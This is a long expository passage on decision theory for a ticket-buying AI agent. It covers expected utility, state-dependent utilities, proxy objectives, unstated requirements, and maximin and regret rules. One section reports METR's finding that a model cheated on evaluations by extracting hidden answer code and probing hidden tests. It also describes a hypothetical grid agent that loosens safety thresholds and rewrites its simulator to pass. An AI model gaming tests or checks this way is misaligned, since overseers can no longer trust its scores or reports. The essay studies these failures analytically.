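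He could instead make the assumption true by definition, by using "belief" and "utility" to mean only the numbers in the theorem. Then most people would have no beliefs or utilities, because their preferences violate the theorem's conditions.

A behaviourist such as Thoma can accept much of this, because she never claimed that the numbers describe a mind, only that people choose *as if* they had them. Meacham and Weisberg reply that the theorem is then useless for showing that anyone ought to maximise expected utility. Saying that people ought to choose as if they maximised it means only that their preferences should meet the theorem's conditions, which the argument already assumed.

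The philosopher David Christensen had tried to close the gap with a rule about what people ought to prefer. If a person is more confident of rain than of the trip, she ought to prefer winning a prize if it rains to winning the same prize if the trip happens. Meacham and Weisberg accept that only one probability function fits a suitable set of preferences under this rule, but point out that many functions that are not probabilities fit too. One of them replaces each probability $p$ below 1 with $1/(1-p) - 2$. It turns 10% into about −0.9 and 90% into 8, and since it keeps events in the same order, it leads to the same bets. Another philosopher, Lyle Zynda, responds that only the order is real. An agent would need more than that, because "the trip is less likely than not" is true at both 10% and 30%, and the best ticket to buy can differ between them.

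### Advice from a summary

If utility only summarises how a person ranks acts, she can't use it to form the ranking. Suppose she asks a theorist whether to buy B or wait. He needs her utilities and probabilities to answer, but on his own account these depend on her preferences, including whether she prefers buying B to waiting. So he can't advise her until she already has that preference, and by then she doesn't need his advice.

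Meacham and Weisberg argue more generally that if a person's utilities and probabilities are by definition the ones that fit her preferences, anyone who has them already maximises expected utility, so telling her to do so is pointless. Telling her to acquire some utilities and probabilities would rule out no option, because every option maximises expected utility for some choice of the two. With the tickets, changing only the probability of the trip can make any of the three best.

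The usual reply is that she can start by answering a few simple questions. Her answers fix the numbers, which the theorist can then use to decide the hard cases. In the previous section, the risk-averse principal's answers about simple gambles and bets were enough to show that B was better for her than waiting, though the theorist never asked her about B.

This works only if her simple answers are accurate enough, and in this case a small change in one answer would reverse the decision. If she had found a 20-euro bill exactly as good as a 93% chance of paying nothing, instead of a 97% chance, B would have scored 0.892 and waiting would have been the better choice. Few people could say confidently which figure is theirs. She also has to accept the conditions that link the simple cases to the hard one, above all independence, which someone who makes Allais's choices and stands by them does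 not accept.

Even someone who accepts the conditions may still feel that she would rather wait when the calculation favours B. Under the theory, she has to revise either the simple answers or the feeling, but the theory doesn't determine which. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* says that if utility is only a measure of preference, decision theory can guide a person's actions only "to a certain extent".

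*Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran 2014) proposes starting instead from probabilities and utilities, and deriving from them the preferences a person ought to have. It takes as basic only the preferences that dominance requires, such as preferring a ticket to an otherwise identical one that costs more in every state. An agent also has to work from probabilities and utilities to preferences. It has no feeling about B that could conflict with the calculation, so the simple-questions reply suits it better than it suits a person. But it also depends more on the numbers, because it will keep using them after circumstances change.

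### When a euro is worth more in one state than in another

So far the utility of a bill has depended only on its size. The principal in the earlier example has a utility of minus the cost and gives the trip a 10% chance. Now consider a freelancer who earns a large fee if she travels. If the trip falls through, she gets no fee and is short of money, so each euro she pays matters more to her. Her utilities are *state-dependent*, meaning that the same bill has a different utility in different states. She gives the trip a 50% chance, and her utilities are 0.2 times the first principal's if it happens and 1.8 times if it doesn't.

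| | First woman: trip | First woman: no trip | Freelancer: trip | Freelancer: no trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A: fixed ticket | −100 | −100 | −20 | −180 |
| B: refundable ticket | −160 | −20 | −32 | −36 |
| C: wait | −240 | 0 | −48 | 0 |

Both women have expected utilities of −100 for A, −34 for B and −24 for waiting. They will agree about every other act as well, because expected utility depends only on probability multiplied by utility, and 0.5 × 0.2 is 0.1 while 0.5 × 1.8 is 0.9. In general, for any positive numbers $k(s)$,

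$$\Pr(s)\,u(x) = \frac{\Pr(s)}{k(s)} \times k(s)\,u(x),$$

and the new weights $\Pr(s)/k(s)$ are probabilities as long as they add up to 1. By choosing suitable values of $k$, a theorist can give the trip any probability strictly between 0 and 1 and still match all her choices.

The drum of numbered balls doesn't help, because the first woman and the freelancer are both indifferent between winning 100 euros if the trip happens and winning it if one of ten balls out of 100 is drawn. The freelancer thinks the trip is five times as likely as drawing one of those balls, but a prize that comes with the trip is worth only a fifth as much to her as one that depends on the balls, which she may win whether or not she travels.

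Savage's theorem does single out one probability for each set of preferences, but only because it requires each outcome to have the same utility in every state. It would therefore assign the freelancer the first woman's 10%. Meacham and Weisberg note that the standard theorems can't correctly represent people with state-dependent utilities, and that real people arguably have them. They also report a 1990 objection by Schervish and colleagues. If the theorems showed how people ought to be, it would be irrational for money to matter more in one state than in another, which is hard to believe.

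An agent that only reproduces its principal's choices can use either description. The trouble starts when it changes one of the inputs. Suppose it finds statistics suggesting that trips like hers go ahead 40% of the time, and it replaces her probabilities with 0.4 and 0.6. (Whether it should do so is a separate question.)

| | First woman's utilities | Freelancer's utilities |
|---|---|---|
| A | −100 | −116 |
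| B | −76 | −34.4 |
| C | −96 | −19.2 |

With the first set of utilities the agent buys B, and with the second it waits. The first woman should stop waiting once the chance of the trip passes 20%, and the freelancer should stop once it passes about 69%. However long a record the agent had of their earlier choices, it could not tell which of them it was working for.

A strict behaviourist might say that there is no fact about which description is correct. He could still look for one in later choices, by showing the principal the statistics and seeing whether she then buys B or waits. This would distinguish the two women if both came to believe the 40% figure. But Hausman's objection applies again, because the behaviourist has to know that they believed it to interpret the result.

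A theorist could also describe the outcomes more fully, so that "pay 100 euros with the fee coming" and "pay 100 euros without it" are different outcomes with different utilities. But Savage's method then requires the freelancer to rank an act under which the trip is cancelled and she still gets the fee for it. The simplest remedy is to ask her how likely she thinks the trip is. An agent that plans to replace her beliefs needs her answer, because it is evidence about those beliefs that her choices can't provide.

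### Are preferences the right thing to give an agent?

All of this assumes that an agent should satisfy its principal's preferences if it can find out what they are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). AI alignment is the technical project of making AI systems reliably act according to human values. The paper identifies several views common in the field, including that a system serving one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and that a system serving many people should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences. The ticket agent is a small example of the first view.

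Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as the basis for describing what people value, for finding out what they value, or for deciding what an AI system should do. Preferences come from values and reasons, and a ranking leaves these out. Two principals might both prefer the train to the plane, one because she is afraid of flying and the other because of the emissions. An agent that knows only the ranking can't tell which of them would mind if it booked a flight for a colleague. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have AI systems follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected could agree on, much as we expect a human travel agent to follow the norms of the job.

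*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people's preferences change, and that they have preferences at several levels and over different periods. The principal might want a refundable fare today and also want to spend less on travel this year, and it isn't obvious which preference the agent should serve. Her preferences also form partly through dealing with the system. Suppose the agent keeps warning her about cancellations until she always asks for refundable fares. It then satisfies her preferences perfectly. If we judge the agent only by whether she gets what she asks for, we can't distinguish it from one that respected her judgement.

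Defenders of preferences already knew about many of these difficulties. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* acknowledges that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who favours the approach, had discussed changing preferences, antisocial preferences and the difficulty of inferring preferences from behaviour. Defenders can treat these as problems to solve within the approach, for example by taking into account the principal's preferences about how the agent influences her. They can also ask where the norms of a role come from, if not from what people want.

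The two sides differ less over buying tickets than they seem to. A travel agent's main duty is to book what the customer wants, within limits such as honesty about the price, so a software agent built around that role would still need to know her tastes and beliefs. The role would add constraints that her preferences alone might not supply, including a rule against frightening her into buying the refundable fare.

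## Listing the outcomes, and what happens when some are left out

The ticket table already listed two states and five possible bills. A real principal just says something like "get me to Thursday's meeting", and the agent's builder has to decide which states and outcomes to list, including whether to make a cancelled meeting a separate state and whether to use the bill as the outcome. Savage's theorem doesn't provide these lists, because it assumes they are already given. Anything the builder leaves out can't influence what the agent buys.

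### Options as short programs

*Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2018) starts one step earlier, with options as people describe them, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM". That description mentions neither a state nor an outcome. In this theory, an option is a short computer program built from *tests*, which are yes/no questions about the world, and *primitive choices*, which are things a person can simply do. She can combine them into instructions such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy 100 shares of it, otherwise buy Google", and put one instruction inside another. A second version of the language also lets her randomise with known probabilities.

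Suppose the principal's only test is whether the client confirms the meeting by Monday, and her primitive choices are buying ticket A, buying ticket B and waiting. One program is "if the client confirms, buy A; otherwise, wait". The test has two answers and each can lead to any of three choices, so there are nine different programs. An agent could carry out all nine, unlike most of the acts Savage asks her to rank.

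The main condition on her preferences is an axiom called *cancellation*. These four programs illustrate it.

| Program | If the client confirms | If the client doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | buy A | buy A |
| 2 | buy B | buy B |
| 3 | buy A | buy B |
| 4 | buy B | buy A |

Programs 1 and 2 together contain one A and one B in each column, and so do programs 3 and 4. Since the two pairs offer the same things in every case, she can't favour one pair over the other under the axiom. If she finds program 1 at least as good as 3, she must find 4 at least as good as 2. This is reasonable because both comparisons depend only on whether A is at least as good as B when the client hasn't confirmed.

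For two pairs, the cancellation axiom amounts to Savage's sure-thing principle. Because it applies to lists of any length, it is stronger than the sure-thing principle and transitivity combined. Blume and colleagues construct a ranking of nine acts that satisfies both conditions but violates cancellation.

Their theorem covers any set of these programs, so she needn't rank every program the language allows. If she can compare any two programs in the set, her ranking satisfies cancellation exactly when some choice of states, outcomes, probability measure and utility function reproduces it by expected utility. Each state is then one full set of answers to the tests. If her ranking has gaps, the theorem requires a slightly stronger axiom and gives a set of probability and utility pairs. She finds one program at least as good as another only when its expected utility is at least as high under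 every pair. Each state then also includes a way of filling the gaps, as though she were uncertain about her own preferences as well as about the client.

The theorem may not give a builder a precise probability or outcomes detailed enough to rank new options. Suppose she ranks program 1 first, then 3, then 4, then 2. Any probability of confirmation above one half fits this ranking, whether it is 51% or 99%. The outcomes in the simplest representation are just "has ticket A" and "has ticket B". They don't include money, so an agent couldn't use them to rank a fare it hadn't seen.

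Blume and colleagues acknowledge a deeper problem with their proof, which first lets utilities vary from state to state, as the freelancer's did in the previous section, and then redefines the outcomes until the variation disappears. They conclude that separating beliefs from desires makes sense here only if something outside the theory justifies how the outcomes are defined. They also prove a version for cases such as insurance, where the outcomes are sums of money that the theorist can take as given. This version needs randomised programs and further axioms.

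Real instructions are often vague about their results too. Bjorndahl and Halpern (2023), in *Sequential Language-based Decisions*, consider actions of the form "make this true", such as setting the minimum wage at 15 dollars, which leaves open whether businesses close as a result. Their representation theorem, which also covers plans with several steps, derives a *selection function* along with the probabilities and utilities. For each starting state, this function gives the state that the person expects the action to bring about. "Book me a morning train" asks for an action of this kind. The principal may like the instruction because she pictures the 10 a.m. train, in which case an agent that books a different morning train will follow the instruction but disappoint her.

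### Two descriptions of the same risk

Treating options as descriptions also helps explain a 1982 experiment in which McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group saw how many patients out of 100 would be alive at each stage.

| Patients alive out of 100 | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| After the treatment | 90 | 100 |
| After one year | 68 | 77 |
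| After five years | 34 | 22 |

The other group saw the same figures presented as deaths, with 10 patients dying during or just after surgery and none dying from radiation. In the first group, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% in the second.

The two groups' problems are identical when written as a table of states and outcomes. Blume and colleagues treat "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" as separate tests. Their axioms require a person to treat the two as equivalent only if the equivalence is part of her *theory*, the set of statements she takes for granted. Someone whose theory lacks it could choose surgery under one description and radiation under the other and still maximise expected utility, because her states can include some in which one description is true and the other false.

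The drawback is that a theorist who may decide afterwards which equivalences a person recognises can accommodate many odd pairs of answers, much as theorists used regret to accommodate Allais's choices. Blume and colleagues reply that experimenters already make an assumption of this sort without testing it. An experimenter who thinks a subject's answers look inconsistent has assumed that she read the problem as he did. The cancellation axiom, by contrast, applies directly to choices that the experimenter can observe.

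"You get 140 euros back if you cancel" and "cancelling costs you 20 euros" both describe ticket B, but a principal might react to them differently. An agent that uses only one wording will learn preferences that partly reflect that wording.

### Attributes, and when their utilities add up

A builder who has no ranking of programs to work from usually breaks each outcome into *attributes*, such as price, arrival time and comfort. The simplest utility function gives each attribute a utility of its own and adds them:

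$$u(\text{ticket}) = u_1(\text{price}) + u_2(\text{arrival}) + u_3(\text{comfort}).$$

Three attributes with ten levels each give 1,000 combinations. If the utility of a combination is the sum of the utilities of its levels, the builder needs only 30 numbers, one for each level, which he can get by questioning the principal.

An agent can add up the utilities of separate attributes only if the attributes don't interact. Suppose the principal's train leaves at 4 a.m. or 10 a.m., her seat is reclining or ordinary, and a fair coin decides which combination she gets.

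| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | 4 a.m., reclining seat | 10 a.m., ordinary seat |
| Second toss | 4 a.m., ordinary seat | 10 a.m., reclining seat |

Both tosses give her a 50% chance of the early train and a 50% chance of the reclining seat. If the utilities add, the tosses have the same expected utility and she should be indifferent. But she may well prefer the first, because a reclining seat is worth more to her when she needs to sleep. In general, an expected-utility maximiser has additive utilities exactly when she cares only about the chances of each level of each attribute, and not about which levels come together. If her utilities don't add, the builder can give each combination of seat and departure its own utility, or replace the two attributes with one, such as how rested she is when she arrives.

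### The 4 a.m. train

Now suppose the client has confirmed a meeting at 2 p.m., so the agent only has to pick a non-refundable ticket. The table gives the principal's utilities in euros, with departure time as a fourth attribute. We assume that the utilities of the attributes can be added together.

| Ticket | Price | Arrival | Comfort | Departure time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket A, leaves at 10 a.m. | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
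| Leaves at 10.30, no reserved seat | −90 | −10 | −15 | 0 | −115 |
| Leaves at 4 a.m. | −70 | 0 | 0 | −60 | −130 |

If the builder scores the agent on price alone, it books the 4 a.m. train. It ranks the three tickets in the opposite order to the principal. Measured by price, the booking saves 30 euros, but the principal is worse off by the equivalent of 30 euros.

Adding arrival time and comfort doesn't change the result. The early train arrives in plenty of time and has a good seat, so it still wins by 30 points. The builder forgot to include how early the traveler would have to get up.

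Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, doubt that more care would solve the problem. They compare the builder to someone drafting a contract. Economists accept that complete contracts are routinely impossible, partly because foreseeing and writing down every contingency costs too much, and they study how best to write incomplete ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI researchers should treat objectives the same way.

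### How bad can an omission get?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under some conditions, leaving attributes out of an agent's objective can lower the principal's utility by any amount. In their model, the principal cares about $L$ attributes of the world and prefers more of each. The agent's objective, which they call a *proxy*, includes only some of them. A resource constraint limits how much of everything there can be at once, and each attribute has a minimum level. The agent keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as far as possible.

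Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Her utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these start at 1 each, with diversity and well-being at 7 each, so that her utility is 16. As the agent shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, her utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls. If no attribute can go below zero, the agent stops with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, which gives her a utility of about 14.1. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to about 14.1.

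The paper's first theorem is that if the agent settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little further and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes.

In the example she lost only about 2 points, because the floor was zero. Their second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first, a technical one, is that for any level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a *compact* set. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain this loosely as meaning that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor, and how low depends on the level of utility you name. When both conditions hold, full optimisation pushes her utility below that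 level, however carefully the designer chooses the proxy's attributes. If the compactness condition fails, some incomplete proxy and some way of optimising it will keep bringing her utility back above a fixed level.

Compactness is guaranteed if utility and resource use both add up across attributes, each extra unit of any attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources, and the utility gained per extra unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the amount of an attribute grows.

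A ticket purchase doesn't meet these conditions. The seller offers a finite list, so the agent can do no worse than the worst ticket on it, which in the table above leaves her worse off by the equivalent of 30 euros. The two kinds of attribute also needn't conflict. If the cheapest train is also the quietest, an agent that ignores noise does no harm by ignoring it. But an agent that can do more than pick from a list can produce worse outcomes. If it may build its own route from separate tickets, it can save money by including a night on a station bench or a six-minute connection.

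Reviewers also had reservations about the theorem. NeurIPS (2020), a machine-learning conference, published a favourable meta-review with the paper, but it recorded doubts about how far the results apply to current systems. One reviewer restated the theorem, roughly, as the claim that an optimal agent performs arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists, which makes it sound nearly circular. I think the theorem is a little better than that, because it also shows that optimising the proxy will take the agent into the bad region, when one might have hoped the agent would usually stay away.

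Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two solutions. One is to require the agent to leave every unmentioned attribute as it found it, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. For the tickets, the agent would find the cheapest fare among trains that leave when she normally travels. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

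The principal can also replace the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees improvement if the agent never wastes resources and moves slowly enough between revisions, and if the proxy always consists of the attributes that currently matter most to her. If the agent is free to destroy something valuable for a negligible gain, improvement is not guaranteed, and in the worst case she does best to switch the agent off at once. The later section on uncertain utilities covers agents that defer to their principal.

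### Don't language models know this already?

A reader might object that nobody would build such a ticket agent today. A large language model has already learned from human writing that people dislike leaving home in the middle of the night, so the builder can write a short list and let the model supply the rest.

Language models meet some of the requirements that a prompt leaves out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, including giving travel advice. They gave models prompts that stated half of a task's requirements and measured how often the models met the other half. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was highest for formatting requirements (70.7%) and lowest for requirements that apply only in certain conditions, such as warning about the weather (22.9%).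 Many of a traveller's needs are conditional in this way. For example, she needs a reminder about visas only if she is going abroad.

The models in that study date from early 2025 or before, and the strongest guessed right more often than the weakest, so current ones probably do better. A more lasting worry is that the builder has no guarantee the guesses will stay the same. When Yang and colleagues replaced one version of a model with the next, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem, because performance fell by as much as 19% as the prompts grew longer.

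Newer agents still have trouble with requirements that customers don't state. *EComAgentBench* (2026) tested seven models on 662 shopping tasks. Their average accuracy fell from 51.8% on tasks with at most one implicit requirement to 27.2% on tasks with three or more. Extra stated requirements had no such effect. One model, GPT-5.4, met 88.1% of the constraints visible in the request but only about 70% of those it had to find in the customer's profile or learn by asking.

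*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) reports that the best of 16 models satisfied every requirement in only 48.3% of 205 scenarios. In one type of scenario, a user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space, and naturally doesn't want to lose files that have no backup. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, so the 48.3% comes from deliberately hard cases and tells us little about how often an agent would go wrong with an ordinary request.

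People leave things out even with the full instruction in front of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a study in which paid annotators had to convey complete instructions through a chat window and did so only 34% of the time.

### High scores by the wrong means

Common sense also doesn't help if the agent has learned to pursue the score instead of the purpose behind it. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task rules out. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected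 answer. In others it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
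| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. A builder who looked only at the scores would credit the model with tasks more than twenty times as long as METR's usual method does.

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust, and its tests can reliably measure only horizons much shorter than 270 hours. It also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how much a model cheats, so a different set-up might have led to less cheating. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

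Unlike the forgotten departure time, the wish omitted here was in the instructions for some of the tasks, which explicitly prohibited what the model did. A score that only checked the answers would still have missed the violation. A ticket agent scored on price could similarly buy a cheap student fare for a principal who isn't a student. The booking would go through, but she would be in trouble if an inspector asked for her student card.

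A builder can forbid student fares once he has seen one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, agree that most known cases of this behaviour, called *reward hacking*, are harmless and that designers can usually fix them. They worry about much more capable agents whose objectives depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. They imagine a superintelligent coding agent that manages an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer could rule out either of these tricks, but could not rule out every possible trick in advance.

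They support this with a lower bound on the information a safe objective must contain. The bound is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer must describe before the agent is likely to find one it can bring about. In a complex environment, that number could run into millions or billions.

The first version of the proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is the assumption that a language model's common sense most plausibly breaks, since a model can predict that people who hate 4 a.m. trains also hate 3 a.m. trains. Marklund and colleagues allow for some generalisation in a second theorem, which groups similar outcomes and gives every outcome in a group the same value. They argue that the number stays very large, but the theorem still assumes that the value of one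 group reveals nothing about the value of another, and they leave a fuller treatment to later work.

They also prove that an imperfect objective can be useful if the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. Under mild conditions, however little information the designer can supply, some objective and some amount of optimisation will beat the best the designer could do without any information. The method keeps the agent close to a default behaviour that is harmless but not very useful. The theorem doesn't determine how close the agent should stay. A ticket agent could default to the trains its principal has caught before, and depart from them only when the saving is large.

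## Choosing a decision rule

Once the builder has listed the states and outcomes, he has to choose a decision rule before he asks the principal anything, because the rule determines what he needs to find out. With maximin, the agent needs only her ranking of the outcomes. With minimax regret, it also needs the sizes of the differences between her utilities, and with expected utility, it needs probabilities too.

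The builder has good reason to ask few questions. In *Preference Handling*, Brafman and Domshlak point out that people who use online shopping tools are reluctant to give much time or information, and that nobody can train them first. In their view, probabilities and utility functions belong mainly to complex decisions that people make with a professional analyst's help. But the rules also lead to different purchases. In the table, utility is again minus the cost.

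| Rule | What the agent must know about tastes | What it must know about beliefs | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | ranking of outcomes | nothing | A |
| Minimax regret | utility differences | nothing | B |
| Expected utility | utility differences | one probability per state | C, if the trip has a 10% chance |
| Maxmin expected utility | utility differences | a set of possible probabilities | B, for a range of 10% to 40%; A, for 10% to 70% |
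| Choquet expected utility | utility differences | a number for every event | depends on the numbers |

### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin ranks each act $a$ by its worst utility,

$$w(a) = \min_{s} u(a(s)).$$

As in the first section, this leads the agent to buy A. The agent can make this choice even if the principal has described the bills only in words. On her earlier scale, the worst result is "tolerable" for A, "bad" for B and "terrible" for waiting, and the agent doesn't have to decide how far apart these words are.

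Minimax regret compares each act with the best one available in the same state. For a menu $M$ of available acts, the regret of act $a$ in state $s$ is

$$r(a,s) = \max_{b \in M} u(b(s)) - u(a(s)),$$

and the agent chooses the act whose largest regret is smallest.

| | Regret if the trip happens | Regret if it doesn't | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: buy the fixed ticket | 0 | 100 | 100 |
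| B: buy the refundable ticket | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| C: wait | 140 | 0 | 140 |

The agent therefore buys B. Chu and Halpern explain what the largest regret measures. If the principal holds B, then learns whether the trip will happen and gets a chance to change her mind, no other option can save her more than 60 euros. (An agent can apply the same rule when it is unsure of the principal's utilities instead of the state, which the next section covers.)

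This choice depends on how far apart her utilities are. Suppose a different principal has very little money until payday. She can manage a bill of 100 euros but not one of 160, so her utilities for bills of 0, 20, 100, 160 and 240 euros are 100, 98, 90, 40 and 0. The largest regrets are then 10 for A, 50 for B and 90 for waiting, so the agent buys A. She ranks the five bills in the same order as the first principal, so an agent that knew only her ranking could not have calculated these regrets.

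Neither rule uses probabilities, so the agent buys the same ticket whether the trip has a 1% or a 99% chance of happening. That is an advantage when the agent has no evidence about the trip, but it wastes any evidence the agent does have.

### When the worst case decides everything

The argument for maximin is that it guarantees a maximum cost. With ticket A, the principal never pays more than 100 euros. Chu and Halpern describe the rule as treating nature as an adversary who always picks the worst state for the act the principal has chosen. This would be sensible if someone were trying to increase her costs, but the client's decision to cancel doesn't depend on which ticket the principal holds.

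A central objection to maximin is that it concentrates on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are (Puppe and Schlag, 2006). This matters in the ticket example from the first section. Counting the 500 euros that the trip was worth to the principal made no difference to an agent that maximised expected utility, but it changes what a maximin agent buys.

| | Trip happens | Trip does not happen | Worst |
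|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | −100 | −100 |
| B | 340 | −20 | −20 |
| C | 260 | 0 | 0 |

Every outcome without the trip is now worse than every outcome with it, so the agent looks only at the column for a cancelled trip and decides to wait. Minimax regret still selects B, because the extra 500 euros raises all three options equally if the trip happens and leaves the differences between them unchanged.

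So a builder who chooses maximin has to be careful about what he counts as part of an outcome. The formal case for the rule is also weaker here. In 1954 the mathematician John Milnor gave a set of axioms that single out maximin. Puppe and Schlag show that the axioms still do so when different states allow different outcomes, provided that the ranges of payoffs overlap. If the payoffs in some states are always lower than in all the others, the axioms also permit a rule that ignores the bad states. An agent that ignored the cancelled trip would buy A.

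Leonard Savage had a different objection. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, traces it to a worry that the chooser might ignore even extensive information. Suppose the client's secretary already knows whether the meeting will happen and will tell the agent for 5 euros. The agent could then buy A if the trip is on and nothing if it is off, spending 105 or 5 euros in total. With maximin it refuses, because paying for the information raises its worst-case cost from 100 euros to 105. It would refuse even if she charged one cent. If it maximised expected utility and gave the trip a 10% chance, it would pay up to 14 euros, because knowing the answer reduces the average ticket cost from 24 euros to 10.

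Savage proposed minimax regret instead. It works in this example because buying the information never leaves the principal more than 5 euros worse off than the best alternative. But Sadler reports that the statistician Giovanni Parmigiani later suggested that minimax regret has the same flaw.

Researchers are still working on how minimax regret should handle new information. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives axioms for a version that is *dynamically consistent*. Roughly, this means that a person who plans how to respond to each possible piece of data will still want to follow the plan when the data arrive.

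### A ticket that nobody buys

Minimax regret has a stranger property. Suppose the seller adds ticket D, a promotional fare that costs 30 euros if the principal travels and 300 euros if she doesn't.

| | Regret if the trip happens | Regret if it doesn't | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 130 | 20 | 130 |
| C | 210 | 0 | 210 |
| D | 0 | 300 | 300 |

The agent now buys A instead of B. Ticket D is the worst of the four by this measure, but it affects the other tickets' scores because it is the cheapest if the trip happens. If the agent compared the tickets two at a time, B would beat each of the other three, but A wins when all four are on offer.

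Minimising regret violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the condition that adding an option nobody chooses shouldn't change the choice among the others. Expected utility and maximin satisfy it because they score each act independently of the other available acts. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which a player who minimises regret finds three of her four actions equally good. When one of the three becomes unavailable, she strictly prefers one of the remaining two to the other. No single preference relation fits both choices. Describing them requires a *choice function*, which lists the acts she would accept from each set of available acts.

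An agent that uses a regret-based rule can't save a ranking of tickets and reuse it when the fares change. Its builder also has to decide which tickets count as available, because including other train companies' tickets, or a cheap fare that sold out a minute ago, may change the regret figures.

In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) defends this kind of dependence. He argues that a rational person who can't assign probabilities should choose robustly, and that robust choices inherently depend on context and may legitimately break the usual consistency conditions. In the example, how badly the principal does by paying 160 euros depends on whether she could have travelled for 100 or for 30.

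This defence is more convincing for a person choosing for herself than for an agent buying from a seller who chooses which fares to offer. If the trip has a 10% chance of happening, the seller earns an average of 34 euros from B and 100 from A. Advertising a fare that no one will buy therefore earns the seller an average of 66 euros more from each customer whose agent minimises regret.

This manipulation works only if the new ticket is better than all the existing ones in at least one state, because otherwise the regret figures don't change. A *decoy*, a ticket that is worse than A in every state and is added only to make A look good, therefore has no effect. *Maximin Safety* (2015) studies a rule that responds to decoys. The rule measures how far each act is above the worst one available in each state, and selects the act whose smallest margin is largest. From the original three tickets,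 it selects B. When the seller adds a ticket that costs 110 euros if the principal travels and 200 if she doesn't, the rule selects A, although A is cheaper than the new ticket in both states.

### A range of probabilities

An agent often knows something about the chance of a trip without knowing enough to give one figure. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed *maxmin expected utility* for such cases. The agent takes a set $\mathcal{P}$ of probability measures, works out the expected utility of each act under every one of them, and ranks the acts by the lowest result:

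$$MMEU(a) = \min_{\Pr \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_{s} \Pr(s) \times u(a(s)).$$

| | Expected utility at 10% | At 40% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| B | −34 | −76 | −118 |
| C | −24 | −96 | −168 |

If the agent knows only that the chance lies between 10% and 40%, the lowest values are −100 for A, −76 for B and −96 for waiting, so it buys B. If the range is 10% to 70%, the lowest values are −100, −118 and −168, so it buys A. With a range of 0% to 100%, the rule gives the same answer as maximin, and with a single probability, it is the same as maximizing expected utility.

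Only the top of the range matters here, because B and waiting both cost more when the trip happens. A builder who raises the top from 40% to 70% to be safe therefore changes what the agent buys. As with maximin, the result also depends on whether he counts the 500 euros that the trip is worth. If he does, every option has its lowest expected utility at 10%, and the agent waits with either range.

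The rule's main attraction is that it explains common choices about Ellsberg's urn, in which 30 of 90 balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown mix. If the number of black balls could be anything from 0 to 60, then in the worst case a 100-dollar bet is worth 33 dollars on red, nothing on black, 33 dollars on red or yellow, and 67 dollars on black or yellow. Someone who uses the rule therefore prefers red to black, and black or yellow to red or yellow, as many people do. Nehring agrees with two critics, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, that theories of aversion to unknown odds have not shown these choices to be rational.

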